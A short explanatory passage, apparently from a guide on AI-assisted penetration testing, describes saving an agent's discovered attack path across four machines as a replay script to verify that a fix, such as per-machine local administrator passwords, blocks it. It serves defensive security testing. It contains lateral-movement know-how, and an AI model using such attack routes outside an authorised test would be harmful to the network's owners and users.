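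If the harness keeps a good record of an attack that a model discovered, fixed code can replay it. Suppose an agent takes over all four machines on the example network, and the harness saves the exploit and the three logins as a script. The company then gives every machine its own local administrator password and runs the script. The script gets into W and F but fails at A, so the company knows that the change blocked this route. It doesn't have to pay for another run of the model or wonder whether the model just behaved differently.

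A failure at D would prove less, since the network administrator might simply have logged off A. The script also tests only the recorded route, so the company would need a model or a person to look for other routes.
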